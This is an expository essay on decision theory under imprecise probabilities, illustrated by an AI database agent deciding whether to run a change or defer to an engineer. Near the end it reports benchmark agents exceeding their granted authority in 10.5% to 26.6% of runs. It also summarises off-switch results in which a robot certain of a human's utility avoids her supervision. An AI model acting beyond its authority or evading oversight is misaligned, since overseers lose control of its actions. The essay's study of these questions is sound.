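Troffaes's coin, whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70, reveals an odd feature of the cautious rules. The agent must choose one of six gambles:

| Gamble | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | 0.60 |
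| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | 1.95 |

Γ-maximin and minimax regret both select gamble 5, though under minimax regret it is only narrowly ahead of gamble 3. Γ-maximax selects gamble 2. Gamble 5 is not the best choice at any probability in the interval, because it is worth 2.35 and the best gamble is always worth at least 2.40. As heads becomes more probable, the best choice changes from gamble 2 to gamble 3 and then to gamble 1.

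Γ-maximax cannot produce such a result. Troffaes proves that its choices are always E-admissible. The chosen action reaches its upper expectation under some distribution. Any action with a higher expectation under that distribution would also have a higher upper expectation, so Γ-maximax would have chosen it instead. For Γ-maximin he proves only that the choice is maximal. If an alternative had a higher expectation under every distribution, its lowest expectation would be higher too, so Γ-maximin would have chosen it.

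The agent can reasonably choose gamble 5. As with the partial run, it knows that some alternative is better but not which one, and a wrong guess could turn out much worse. Gamble 2 might be worth only 1.20, while gamble 5 never falls short of the best by more than 0.53. An action that protects against several possibilities will often be second best in each of them.

Troffaes has a better argument against gamble 5. A random draw that gives gamble 2 with probability 20% and gamble 3 with probability 80% has an expected payoff of 2.40 on either heads or tails, which is better than gamble 5 in both states. If the draw is available, however, an agent using Γ-maximin will choose it, because its lower expectation is 2.40. The draw is also E-admissible, because it ties for best when heads has a probability of 0.4. Once every mixture is available, any Γ-maximin choice is E-admissible if the credal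 set is closed and convex, because the choice is maximal and maximality then agrees with E-admissibility.

So gamble 5 is chosen only when the agent cannot randomise, and the choice is then defensible. Γ-maximin has more serious problems with sequences of decisions, where Teddy Seidenfeld has argued against it.

### An option that nobody takes can change the choice

Suppose the database agent discovers a sixth option, rolling back the whole system to an earlier version. The payoff is −15 if the change is sound, because the company loses a week of good work. The payoff is 75 if the change is faulty, because the fault would be a symptom of wider damage that the rollback repairs. The payoffs of the other five actions do not change. The expected value of rolling back is −15 + 90$p$, which is −10.5 at $p$ = 0.05 and 21 at $p$ = 0.40.

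| Action | Regret at p = 0.05 | Regret at p = 0.40 | Largest regret | Largest regret before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run now | 0 | 27 | 27 | 9 |
| Partial run | 2 | 22 | 22 | 4 |
| Staged run | 2.4 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 2.4 |
| Slow staged run | 4.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 4.2 |
| Hand to a human | 5 | 18 | 18 | 5 |
| Roll back | 18.5 | 0 | 18.5 | not available |

Minimax regret now selects handing over, with a maximum regret of 18.0 against 18.2 for the staged run. The option to roll back reverses the agent's ranking of these two actions, even though their payoffs have not changed and the agent does not roll back.

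Compared with handing over, the staged run is 2.6 units better at the low end of the range and 0.2 worse at the high end. The rollback adds 18 to both regrets at the high end, so the choice between these two actions then depends only on the 0.2 difference. A new option could be said to matter because regret depends on what the agent gave up, but that is hard to accept here. Anyone who can add an option to the agent's list could change its decision this way, and an agent that draws up its own list could reach a different decision just by searching for longer.

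Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and the Hurwicz rule avoid this problem because the score they give each action doesn't depend on which others are available. A new option may rank first, but it doesn't change the order of the old ones. Under Γ-maximin the agent hands over whether or not the rollback is available, though it would do better to randomise if the company let it. Staging the change with probability 90% and rolling back with probability 10% has an expected payoff of 3.9 if the change is sound and 5.7 if it is faulty, both above the 3 units from handing over.

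Denœux gives a similar example with shares. An investor who minimises regret prefers one share to another until a third company, whose share the investor would not buy, enters the comparison. This violates a condition that Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz proposed for choice under complete ignorance: when a list of actions is shortened and some of the chosen actions remain, exactly those should be chosen from the shorter list. They also proposed that duplicate states should make no difference, which rules out treating every state as equally probable. In the same investment example, splitting one economic scenario according to whether there is life on Mars changes which share has the highest average payoff.

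Together with two conditions on relabelling and dominance, and some regularity assumptions, these imply that the choice depends only on each action's best and worst payoffs. Denœux takes this as a strong argument for the Hurwicz rule. But the argument applies to agents with no probabilities, so it supports the rule only by analogy for an agent with a credal set. It also does not determine the pessimism index.

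### Does the most extreme distribution decide everything?

Critics of Γ-maximin usually object that one distribution at the edge of the credal set can determine the choice. For the database agent, every action that carries any risk has its lowest value at $p$ = 0.40, so the rest of the range doesn't affect the decision. If ninety-nine engineers put the probability of a fault at 0.05 and one puts it at 0.40, a set that includes all their opinions runs from 0.05 to 0.40, just as it would if there were only one engineer at each estimate. The agent hands over in both cases.

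Minimax regret depends on both ends of the interval. With the lower end at 0.05, it selects the staged run until the upper end passes 0.90, and the slow staged run after that. Γ-maximin switches between staging and handing over at 0.375.

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, trace this extremity to an assumption called *caution*. They give an agent two rankings. The first contains only preferences that the agent could prove to others, which are those that hold under every distribution in its set, so it leaves many actions unranked. The second is complete and guides what the agent does. A condition called *consistency* requires the second ranking to include every preference in the first. Caution is a much stronger condition that applies when the value of one of two actions is known for sure. Unless the agent can prove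 that the uncertain action is at least as good, the second ranking must place the sure one at least as high.

Caution makes the database agent hand over to a human. Handing over is certain to be worth 3. The staged run is worth more than that over most of the range but only 2.8 at $p$ = 0.40, so the agent cannot prove that staging is at least as good. Given certainty-independence and the basic conditions on both rankings, consistency and caution yield Γ-maximin over exactly the set that defines the provable ranking. An agent that drops caution but keeps uncertainty aversion may use a smaller set for its final choice. If it accepts full independence instead, the smaller set contains a single distribution.

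The main reply to the complaint is that whoever builds the set should know that a worst-case rule will use it. Gilboa and colleagues compare choosing the set to choosing a significance level in a statistical test, since what counts as hard evidence is partly a matter of judgement. They also note that the set in the 1989 theorem comes from the agent's preferences and need not match any set of probabilities the agent is given. The theorem therefore does not imply that an agent should apply Γ-maximin to the set of all distributions it cannot exclude.

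The comparison with a significance level is close, because the agent's choice can depend on a confidence level that its data don't determine. Suppose the agent's log records 4 faults in 22 earlier changes. An exact 95% confidence interval for the fault rate runs from about 0.05 to 0.40, and a 90% interval from about 0.06 to 0.37. Γ-maximin selects handing over if the agent uses the 95% interval as its range, but selects the staged run, which then has a lower expectation of about 3.04, if it uses the 90% interval.

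Under the Hurwicz rule, the designer can make the same decision less visibly, through the choice of index. With two states and an index $\alpha$ of at least one half, the rule ranks actions exactly as Γ-maximin does over a narrower range, so the designer can express moderate caution by changing either the index or the set. For example, an index of 0.75 has the same effect as narrowing a range of 0.05 to 0.40 to roughly 0.14 to 0.31.

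The reply answers the complaint, but once a designer trims the set to make the rule less cautious, the set no longer represents what the evidence allows. An engineer who reads "0.06 to 0.37" may think the agent has ruled out 0.40. It would be clearer to keep the wide set for reporting and for eliminating actions, and to state separately which narrower set the agent uses to make its final choice. The two rankings of Gilboa and colleagues permit this.

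### Adding weights to the set

Another way to stop one remote distribution from deciding everything is to give it little weight. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, rank actions by

$$V(f) = \sum_{p} \mu(p)\,\varphi\big(E_p(f)\big),$$

where $\mu(p)$ is the weight on distribution $p$ and $\varphi$ is an increasing function. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the rule is expected utility with the averaged distribution. If its slope flattens as values rise, bad expected values count for more than good ones, and the agent is averse to not knowing the distribution. Klibanoff and colleagues regard the separation of the two ingredients as a key feature of the model. The weights describe what the agent believes, and the curve describes how much it minds the uncertainty.

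Suppose the database agent gives equal weight to its two theories, which put $p$ at 0.05 and 0.40, and uses $\varphi(x) = -e^{-kx}$, where a larger $k$ means more caution. At $k$ = 1 the staged run is as good as a certain payoff of 3.4, so the agent stages the change. At $k$ = 4 it is as good as a certain 2.97, so the agent hands over. If the weight on the pessimistic theory then falls to 1%, the staged run is as good as a certain 3.95, and the agent stages the change again. That change in weight would make no difference under Γ-maximin.

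To use the rule, the agent must have the weights, and an agent often holds a set because it has no grounds for choosing any. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the rule from axioms about preferences between actions. They study a special case in which the agent believes that data could eventually reveal the true distribution. That belief is plausible for routine database changes, because a long enough log would let the agent distinguish a fault rate of 0.05 from one of 0.40. It is much less plausible for a migration that the company will carry out only once.

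## What can the agent do when nearly every action is permitted?

The Hurwicz rule and minimax regret give the database agent an answer, but both depend on an attitude to uncertainty that somebody must add because the agent's evidence does not supply it. A designer who is unwilling to add one must rely on the elimination rules, which can leave the agent without guidance on which action to choose.

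A wide credal set can paralyze an agent in two ways. Under maximality, nearly every action is permitted, so the agent has no reason to do one thing instead of another. Under a veto rule, which rejects any action that is too harmful under some distribution in the set, nearly every action is forbidden. The first problem calls for more grounds for rejecting actions, and the second for fewer. The database agent is close to the first case.

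### Widening the range removes preferences one by one

At $p$ = 0.225, the middle of its range, the agent can rank all ten pairs of actions, and the staged run beats every alternative. Under maximality, the agent loses its preference between two actions once the range includes the value of $p$ at which they are worth the same. For example, handing over and the slow staged run are worth the same at $p$ = 0.25.

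| Range for p | Preferences left, out of ten | Actions that maximality permits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.225 only | 10 | staged run |
| 0.19 to 0.26 | 8 | staged run |
| 0.14 to 0.31 | 4 | staged run |
| 0.10 to 0.35 | 3 | run now, staged run |
| 0.05 to 0.40 | 1 | all but slow staged run |
| 0.05 to 0.55 | 0 | all five |

The first six losses don't affect the choice, because they concern actions that the staged run still beats. Each of the last four returns one action to the permitted set. Even if $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1, E-admissibility would still permit only running now, the staged run and handing over, because the other two actions are not best at any value of $p$.

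### The argument from cluelessness

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen thinks that uncertainty this wide is normal for anyone who cares about all the consequences of an action. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) compares two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it saves a young child's life for about $4,500 on average. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to give a critically ill child a memorable experience. The nets look like the obvious choice for a donor who only wants to do the most good.

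Mogensen argues that almost all the difference in expected value between the two gifts comes from their long-run effects, because even a tiny change in the risk of human extinction outweighs a child's life. The evidence about those effects is thin and conflicting. Saving children may raise the population, or lower it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population may strain the environment or speed up innovation. A credal set consistent with this evidence will plausibly include some distribution under which the gift to Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value, and under maximality one such distribution is enough to remove the donor's preference for the nets.

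Mogensen admits that he cannot prove the donor's set must be so wide, and that this step rests largely on intuition. He does not insist on maximality either, but thinks it is too plausible to rule out because its rivals have faults of their own, such as the extreme pessimism of Γ-maximin. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities but does not know how to defend them without understating the uncertainty.

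E-admissibility might rule out Make-A-Wish for the donor. If the nets do harm by increasing the population, a gift to family planning might do more good than either charity, and other possible harms might have their own remedies. Make-A-Wish would then resemble the partial run, which is sometimes better than a given rival but never the best option. Mogensen doubts that sufficiently reliable remedies exist. He also objects that E-admissibility conflicts with Ellsberg's choices, but this argument is weak because, as he notes himself, the two rules agree when there are only two options. E-admissibility therefore also permits a bet on the known odds each time.

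Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that an agent may sometimes suspend judgment about which of two outcomes is likelier, without counting them as equally likely. He defends maximality as the right response, so if one strategy is better than another under some of the agent's distributions and worse under others, nothing justifies ranking them. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, adds that people understand the possible consequences of their actions only in very coarse terms. It concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on the basis of its total consequences.

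Nearly every action can be permitted even if the agent does not care about future centuries. Suppose each of the five database actions could set off its own disaster, with a loss of 10,000 units and a probability anywhere from 0 to 1%. For each action, the agent's set of probability distributions includes one under which that action is safe and the other four carry the full 1% risk. Even E-admissibility then permits all five.

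Γ-maximin still selects handing over, but every action now has a lower expectation of −97 or worse. If the upper bound on the probability that handing over leads to disaster rose from 1% to 1.01%, the agent would make the change in stages instead. Critics of imprecise beliefs object more generally that maximality permits every action and worst-case rules make every action look catastrophic.

### Does maximality use only the ends of the range?

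A 2026 objection to maximality is that it uses little of the information in the set. Suppose an agent's probability that a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of human extinction lies between 0.45 and 0.65. The agent can support a pause, oppose one or do neither. Supporting looks better at 0.65 and worse at 0.45, so maximality permits all three. An agent whose set contained only 0.45 and 0.65 would get the same answer.

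This is correct for comparisons between pairs of actions, because the two ends of the range determine whether one action always beats the other. But E-admissibility also uses the values in between, so it permits the staged run. The agent also differs from one that gives the pause an even chance of helping, because a small bonus for supporting a pause would not decide this agent's choice.

Three quarters of the interval favours supporting a pause, which seems to be a reason to support one. Defenders of maximality reply that the length of part of the interval has no meaning. Each distribution is in the set because the evidence did not exclude it, and the agent does not assign a share of its belief to any of them. The figure also depends on the scale, rising to 82.5% when the interval is measured in odds in favour and falling to 67.5% when it is measured in odds against. All three figures are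 above half, but the agent would need a reason to use one of them.

A simpler complaint is that such a permissive rule is useless. Defenders answer that wanting guidance is no evidence for precise beliefs. The database agent's need to decide, for example, is no evidence about whether the change is faulty. That is a good defence of the credal set but a weaker defence of maximality, because a decision rule is meant to guide action and it is fair to criticise one that doesn't. The agent can keep its set and look for something to add to the rule.

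### Staying with the status quo

The economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 that an agent should keep to the status quo unless some alternative is better under every distribution in its set. This leaves the decision to whoever sets the default. If handing over is the default, the database agent hands over, because no alternative is better under every distribution. If the engineers have already scheduled the change to run, the agent runs it for the same reason. The agent would also keep to the staged run or the partial run if either were the default. It would abandon only the slow staged run, because some alternative is better under every distribution.

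Inaction can cause harm too, even when a cautious agent chooses it as the default. Suppose the change closes a security hole. Leaving the database alone is worth 5 if nobody attacks and −45 if somebody does, and the probability of an attack could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.50, whatever $p$ is. Inaction is then worth between −20 and 4. None of the five actions displaces this default, because each is worth less than 4 when $p$ is 0.40. The agent therefore leaves the hole open, although the lower expectation of doing so is −20, far below even the −6 for running the change at once.

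Bewley's default is reasonable if the designer knows that leaving things alone is tolerable. That is a fact about payoffs, and the designer has to establish it separately.

### Levi's second step

Isaac Levi proposed that if several actions are E-admissible, the agent should choose the most secure of them, for example the one with the best worst-case payoff. The database agent could lose 30 units by running now and 2 by doing the staged run, but it always gains 3 by handing over, so it hands over. Measuring security by lower expectation gives the same result.

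Γ-maximin also selects handing over, but it can differ from Levi's method. In Troffaes's coin problem, Γ-maximin selects the gamble that pays 2.35 either way. Levi's first step removes that gamble because it is not the best choice at any probability. His second step selects the gamble that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, the most secure of the three that remain.

A drawback of the two steps is that adding an option the agent does not take can change its choice. Rolling back the system is worth −15 + 90$p$, so it beats handing over at every value of $p$ where the staged run does not. Handing over is then no longer E-admissible, and the agent must choose among running now, the staged run and the rollback. The staged run is the most secure of these, so the agent switches from handing over to staging. Under minimax regret, adding the rollback caused the opposite switch.

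Levi accepted that the whole list of options can matter in this way. A company may find it harder to accept, because the new option made the agent stop calling a human. The second step also doesn't help much in the disaster example, where all five actions pass the first step. The agent is back to comparing worst cases, which are sensitive to small changes in a guessed limit.

### Weighting the distributions

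The agent can also let more plausible distributions count for more. The database agent has some grounds for doing so, because its log of 4 faults in 22 changes is between eleven and twelve times as probable under a fault rate of 4/22 as under either 0.05 or 0.40. An agent could discard the least plausible values (called taking an α-cut), or give each distribution a weight and prefer actions to different degrees.

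Defenders of maximality also reply that if the agent can tell that one distribution is less plausible than another, it should already have dropped the less plausible one, leaving a set whose members it cannot rank. This is too strict for the log, because a rate of 0.40 fits the data worse than 4/22 does but is still a realistic possibility. The reply is more convincing for a one-off migration, or for Mogensen's donor, because there is no record from which to set the weights.

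Preferences that come in degrees can also be reversed by something irrelevant to the choice. Suppose three distributions give action A expected values of 2, 0 and 0, and action B expected values of 0, 0 and 1. If the agent ranks actions by the midpoint between their lowest and highest expected values, it prefers A, by 1 to 0.5. Now add a windfall that the agent will receive whichever action it takes, worth 2 under the third distribution and nothing under the others. A's values become 2, 0 and 2, and B's become 0, 0 and 3, so the agent now prefers B, by 1.5 to 1. Maximality permits both actions with or without the windfall. Averaging with fixed weights avoids the reversal, but it also makes the agent choose as if it had a single probability distribution.

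### Is it unsettled what the agent may do?

The philosopher Susanna Rinard rejects the assumption that every action must be either permissible or impermissible. Her theory in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) borrows from *supervaluationism*, which holds that a statement containing a vague word is definitely true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. Rinard treats each distribution as one way of making the agent's belief precise. An action is determinately permissible if it is permissible under every distribution and determinately impermissible if it is permissible under none. If it is permissible under only some, its permissibility is indeterminate.

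Under Rinard's theory, the partial run and the slow staged run are determinately impermissible for the database agent, and the status of the other three actions is indeterminate. E-admissibility permits exactly those three, so it implies that the agent does nothing wrong by running the change now, while Rinard's theory leaves that unsettled. It is still settled that one of the three is permissible, because every distribution makes one of them best.

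Mogensen's reading of maximality also differs from the supervaluationist one when the distributions disagree about which of two actions is better. He counts the statement that the agent prefers the first action as false, whereas a supervaluationist would count it as neither true nor false.

Rinard's view describes the agent's position well, but it doesn't give the agent a way to choose its next action. A designer could have the agent refer every indeterminate case to a human, but in the database example, referring the case is itself one of the indeterminate actions.

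### Asking a human has a payoff too

Deferring to a human is one of the actions in the decision problem, though people often treat it as a way out. The table gives handing over a fixed value of 3, but a more detailed model would include what the human does. Suppose an engineer reviews the change, runs it if she thinks it sound, and otherwise cancels it for a payoff of 0. Either way, the review reduces the payoff by 1 unit. This review now replaces handing over in the agent's list of actions.

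If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the review is worth 9 − 10$p$. This is more than any other action is worth for every $p$ in the agent's range, so even maximality requires the agent to ask for the review. If the review instead reduces the payoff by 4 units, it is worth 6 − 10$p$. This is always less than the staged run is worth, so maximality rules out asking.

Now suppose the review subtracts 1 unit from the payoff, but she misjudges one in five sound changes and one in five faulty ones. The review is then worth 7 − 14$p$. It is the best action only for $p$ between about 0.115 and 0.167, so E-admissibility permits asking without requiring it. Γ-maximin selects the staged run, because the review is worth only 1.4 at $p$ = 0.40.

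### When does a robot stay under supervision?

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves results about when deferring is best. The results build on a game by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a robot's goal is to maximise a human's utility, which it has to learn. The robot has a new action $x$ to propose in place of the status quo $o$. It can carry out $x$ at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who either allows $x$ or switches the robot off and keeps $o$.

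The robot learns the human's utility function $\nu$ from her stated preferences. A rational human always picks the option with the higher utility. A *bounded-rational* human compares the utilities with some random error, so she sometimes picks the worse one.

| | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain of her utility |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | deferring ties for best | deferring is always optimal |
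| Bounded-rational human | deferring is never optimal | depends on her errors and the robot's uncertainty |

The result for a rational human follows from a short inequality. Deferring to her always yields the better of the two options, and

$$E[\max\{\nu(x), \nu(o)\}] \;\ge\; \max\{E[\nu(x)],\, E[\nu(o)]\}.$$

Suppose $x$ is equally likely to be worth 10 or −4 to her, and the status quo is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 3, while deferring to her has an expected value of 5, because she blocks $x$ when it is worth −4. If she instead makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, deferring is worth 5 − 7$e$, which is less than 3 once $e$ exceeds 2/7. If the robot is already certain that $x$ is worth 10, deferring cannot help, and it lowers the expected value if she might block $x$ by mistake.

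Asking can also carry a penalty. Benavoli and colleagues show that when it does, a robot that is certain of the human's utility never defers, even to a rational human. An uncertain robot defers only if the expected benefit makes up for the penalty. They advise a human who values her supervisory role not to penalise the robot for sending her messages.

Benavoli and colleagues then drop the assumption that the human can rank every pair of options. She may care about several things at once, such as cost and fairness, with a separate utility for each. If a questionnaire forces her to choose between options she cannot compare, she may weigh these concerns differently each time. The robot then mistakes her rational choices for errors, and if it is certain of her utilities, it will avoid her supervision. Benavoli and colleagues solve this by letting her report that two options are incomparable.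 They assume that she keeps the status quo unless the new action is better, which is Bewley's default.

With a rational human, deferring is then never *dominated*, meaning that no other move is certain to be better. This is weaker than being optimal, because acting at once may be undominated too. The robot is therefore permitted to defer, but not always required to.

Here the human's preferences are incomplete, but the robot's beliefs are a single probability distribution over her possible utilities. To the criticism that AI agents should use sets of probabilities instead, Benavoli and colleagues reply that a learner with precise probabilities can learn imprecise preferences. Their theorem therefore does not show that an agent with a credal set about harm will defer.

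Part of the result carries over to credal sets. The inequality holds under each distribution separately, so if asking a rational human doesn't itself reduce utility, asking is at least as good as acting or doing nothing under every distribution in the set. If asking does reduce utility, the agent may again be unable to choose. For example, if the chance that $x$ is good lies between 0.2 and 0.9 and asking reduces utility by 1 unit, asking is better than acting only when that chance is below 0.75, so maximality permits both.

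The game also assumes that the human knows what the robot is unsure about. That is plausible when the robot is unsure about her preferences, but the database agent is unsure whether a change is faulty, and the engineer may not know either. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees can fail if the human and the AI system hold different beliefs about the state of the world.

### Do AI agents ask before they act?

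*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten language models on 156 short scenarios involving files, calendars, purchases and similar tasks. In each scenario, the model could act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature, such as whether the action moved a file to the trash or deleted it permanently. Making an action irreversible reduced how often the models acted by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

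Those figures come from models judging an action that somebody else proposed. Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, and every model asked the user less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments but only 4.2% of the tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the prompt mentioned permission, so the experiment does not identify the cause. The scenarios were also synthetic, and they tested whether the user had authorised an action, not how likely the action was to cause harm.

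AuthorizationBench, another 2026 test that Pochampally describes, used 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. The tested agents exceeded theirs in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often when they asked the user first.

The models did much better with written rules. Pochampally gave three of them explicit policies on when to ask, and their accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. A designer who wants the database agent to consult an engineer when its beliefs don't settle the choice should therefore give it a written rule. The rule could require the agent to call the engineer whenever E-admissibility permits both running the change now and handing it over.

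## Can a series of offers leave the agent worse off for certain?

So far the database agent has faced one decision at a time, but an agent that works for months makes thousands, and a rule that gives a defensible answer to each can still lead to a bad overall result. An agent accepts a *sure loss* if it buys bets that together cost more than they can ever pay. It misses a *sure gain* if it turns down bets that together would have made a profit whatever happened. It *trades down* if it makes a series of swaps, each permitted by its rule, and ends with a worse version of what it had at the start. Critics have accused agents with credal sets of all three. Each charge needs a separate answer, because a rule can be open to one and not another.

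### Buying at the lower expectation

An agent that uses lower expectations as its buying prices, as Walley suggests, never accepts a sure loss. Suppose it buys gambles $f_1, \dots, f_n$ at prices $c_1, \dots, c_n$, none of them above the gamble's lower expectation. Under any distribution $p$ in the credal set,

$$E_p\Big(\sum_i (f_i - c_i)\Big) = \sum_i \big(E_p(f_i) - c_i\big) \ge 0.$$

The purchases cannot lose money in every state, because this total would then be negative. The argument also works for an agent that sells gambles for at least their upper expectation.

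Suppose one ticket pays 10 if the database change is faulty and another pays 10 if it is sound. The probability of a fault lies between 0.05 and 0.40, so the agent would pay up to 0.5 for the first ticket and up to 6 for the second. It would therefore pay at most 6.5 in total for two tickets that together always pay 10.

This protection covers the trades an agent is eager to make, but the agent's rule may permit others. Suppose a seller asks 3.9 for the fault ticket and 9.4 for the other. The fault ticket is worth 4 at $p$ = 0.40, and the other is worth 9.5 at $p$ = 0.05. If the agent judges each ticket alone, maximality and E-admissibility permit both purchases, and Γ-maximax requires them. An agent that buys both pays 13.3 for tickets that together pay 10.

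The midpoint rule has the same fault. If exactly one of three outcomes must occur and the agent has no idea which, the rule values a ticket on each outcome at half the prize. The agent would therefore pay almost one and a half prizes for three tickets that together pay exactly one. A Γ-maximin agent avoids this loss because it buys a ticket only if the ticket's lower expectation is at least the price.

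### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that caution about prices can make an agent miss a sure gain. He imagines offering an agent two bets on a proposition $H$, one right after the other. The agent cares only about money, and it knows that both offers are coming and that its beliefs will not change between them. Its probability $p$ for $H$ lies between 0.1 and 0.8.

| | Dollars if H is true | Dollars if H is false | Expected value | Range |
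|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25p | −5 to 12.5 |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 | 25p − 10 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A precise agent accepts bet A if $p$ is below 0.6 and bet B if $p$ is above 0.4. Every value of $p$ meets at least one of these conditions, so a precise agent never refuses both bets. An agent that holds the whole range of values for $p$ may refuse A because its expected value could be −5 dollars, and then refuse B because its expected value could be −7.5 dollars. It then ends with nothing, although accepting both bets would have earned it 5 dollars for certain.

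Elga requires only that the agent take at least one of the two bets, not both, since an agent confident in $H$ would do better to take B alone. He gives no further argument for this requirement and asks the reader to picture an agent that refuses both.

Elga then looks for a decision rule that meets the requirement and still leaves some point in having a credal set. Permissive rules such as maximality and E-admissibility fail because they allow the agent to refuse both bets. The midpoint rule forbids this, but it makes the agent value a 100-dollar ticket on $H$ at exactly 45 dollars. Elga argues that evidence too thin to justify a probability of 45% is also too thin to justify that price.

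Another proposal is that acting narrows the agent's beliefs. Refusing A would cut the range to between 0.6 and 0.8, and the agent would then accept B. Elga objects that, on this view, someone who puts on a rain poncho should become confident of rain even though they have learned nothing about the weather.

That leaves rules that apply to the whole sequence. The agent might plan to accept B if it refuses A, or its rule might forbid refusing both offers while allowing it to refuse either one. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. In one case she is offered B after refusing A, and in the other she is offered B without ever having had the chance to take A. Accepting or refusing B has the same consequences in both cases, so he thinks that the same choices must be rational in both. He concludes that a perfectly rational agent has precise probabilities.

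### Does it matter what the agent already holds?

*A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud 2013) sets out the argument as three requirements on a decision rule. *Imprecision* requires that the rule not make the agent act like a precise agent in every decision. *Acceptance* forbids an agent that knows both bets are coming from refusing both. *Separability* requires the rule to treat an agent that has refused A like one that was never offered it.

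Γ-maximin meets all three if the agent looks ahead and counts the bets it already holds. The lower expectations of its total holdings are:

| | Accept B | Refuse B |
|---|---|---|
| After accepting A | 5 | −5 |
| After refusing A | −7.5 | 0 |

The agent will make the same choice on B as it made on A. It can work this out before it decides on A, so it is choosing between 5 and 0, and it takes both bets. Several philosophers made this point against Elga, who accepts it in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) but adds that the rule has other problems, such as sometimes making an agent pay to avoid relevant information.

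Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* proves that the result does not depend on the range from 0.1 to 0.8. If the lowest probability of $H$ is above 0.4, bet B has a positive lower expectation, so an agent that has refused A will accept B. If the lowest probability is 0.4 or less, refusing A has a lower expectation of at most 0. Accepting A has a lower expectation of at least 5, because the agent can always add B, so the agent accepts A and again does not refuse both bets.

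The proof assumes that the agent remembers its choices, knows its own beliefs and expects to follow its rule later. Chandler also shows that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance still permit refusing both bets under these assumptions. He leaves Γ-maximax open, but it also rules out refusing both. With Elga's numbers, the agent takes A and then refuses B, because A alone could have an expected value of 12.5.

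Under Γ-maximin, then, the agent refuses B on its own but accepts it when it already holds A. Letting an earlier bet affect a later one may look irrational in an agent that cares only about money. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, answers that the two situations differ in risk, which the agent does care about, since B is risky on its own but removes all the risk when added to A.

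A precise agent's expectations add up, so B contributes the same amount whatever else the agent holds. Lower expectations do not add up. They are −5 for A and −7.5 for B, but 5 for the pair, because no single value of $p$ is bad for both bets. An agent that cares about its total should therefore evaluate a new bet together with those it already holds. Elga's case of Sally is no objection either. She has refused A and holds nothing, so a Γ-maximin agent in her position refuses B, just as it would if it had never been offered A.

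This makes record-keeping part of the decision rule. An AI agent that starts each task without a list of its open commitments will judge each bet alone and refuse both, even if its designer chose Γ-maximin.

### Can the agent predict its own choices?

Mahtani does not think this is an adequate defence of credal sets. The agent must know how it will respond to bet B before it decides on bet A, and she argues that people with imprecise beliefs usually cannot know this. For example, someone with no definite probability for rain in London at midday on a distant date might accept a bet that costs 45 cents and pays a dollar if it rains then, but could as easily have refused it with the same evidence and preferences. She regards this instability as typical of imprecise belief. Rules such as Γ-maximin remove it, so they misdescribe the state of mind they were meant to fit.

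This objection is stronger against a theory of human belief than against a design for a machine. Mahtani allows that someone could adopt an arbitrary policy and follow it reliably, and a designer can write such a policy into software. The objection does apply to an agent that makes each choice by prompting a language model. The same prompt can give different answers on different runs, so that agent cannot assume it will accept B later.

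Her argument also counts against Elga's view. If rational agents have precise beliefs and therefore stable betting behaviour, nearly everyone is irrational whenever they waver over a bet. In her view, planning rules and sequence rules remain serious candidates, provided their defenders can answer Elga's objection about Sally.

### Must a rational agent avoid refusing both?

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's principles of rationality are too strong. They hold that a decision rule must never require an agent to take a sure loss, but may permit it. Maximality meets this standard in Elga's case because it never requires the agent to refuse either bet.

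The distinction is a fair point about rationality, but it does little to reassure a designer, because an agent that settles each open choice by tossing a coin will refuse both bets one time in four.

Sarah Moss also denies that refusing a sure gain is always irrational. In her example, you are deciding whether your elderly mother should live with you or with your sister in a distant city. You conclude that she will be happier with you, so you refuse to trade five local bus tickets, which she would use, for 5,000 frequent flyer miles. The next morning, with no new evidence, you lean the other way and refuse to trade 5,000 miles for six bus tickets. Accepting both offers would have left you one ticket better off, but Moss thinks you have simply changed your mind, as reasonable people do.

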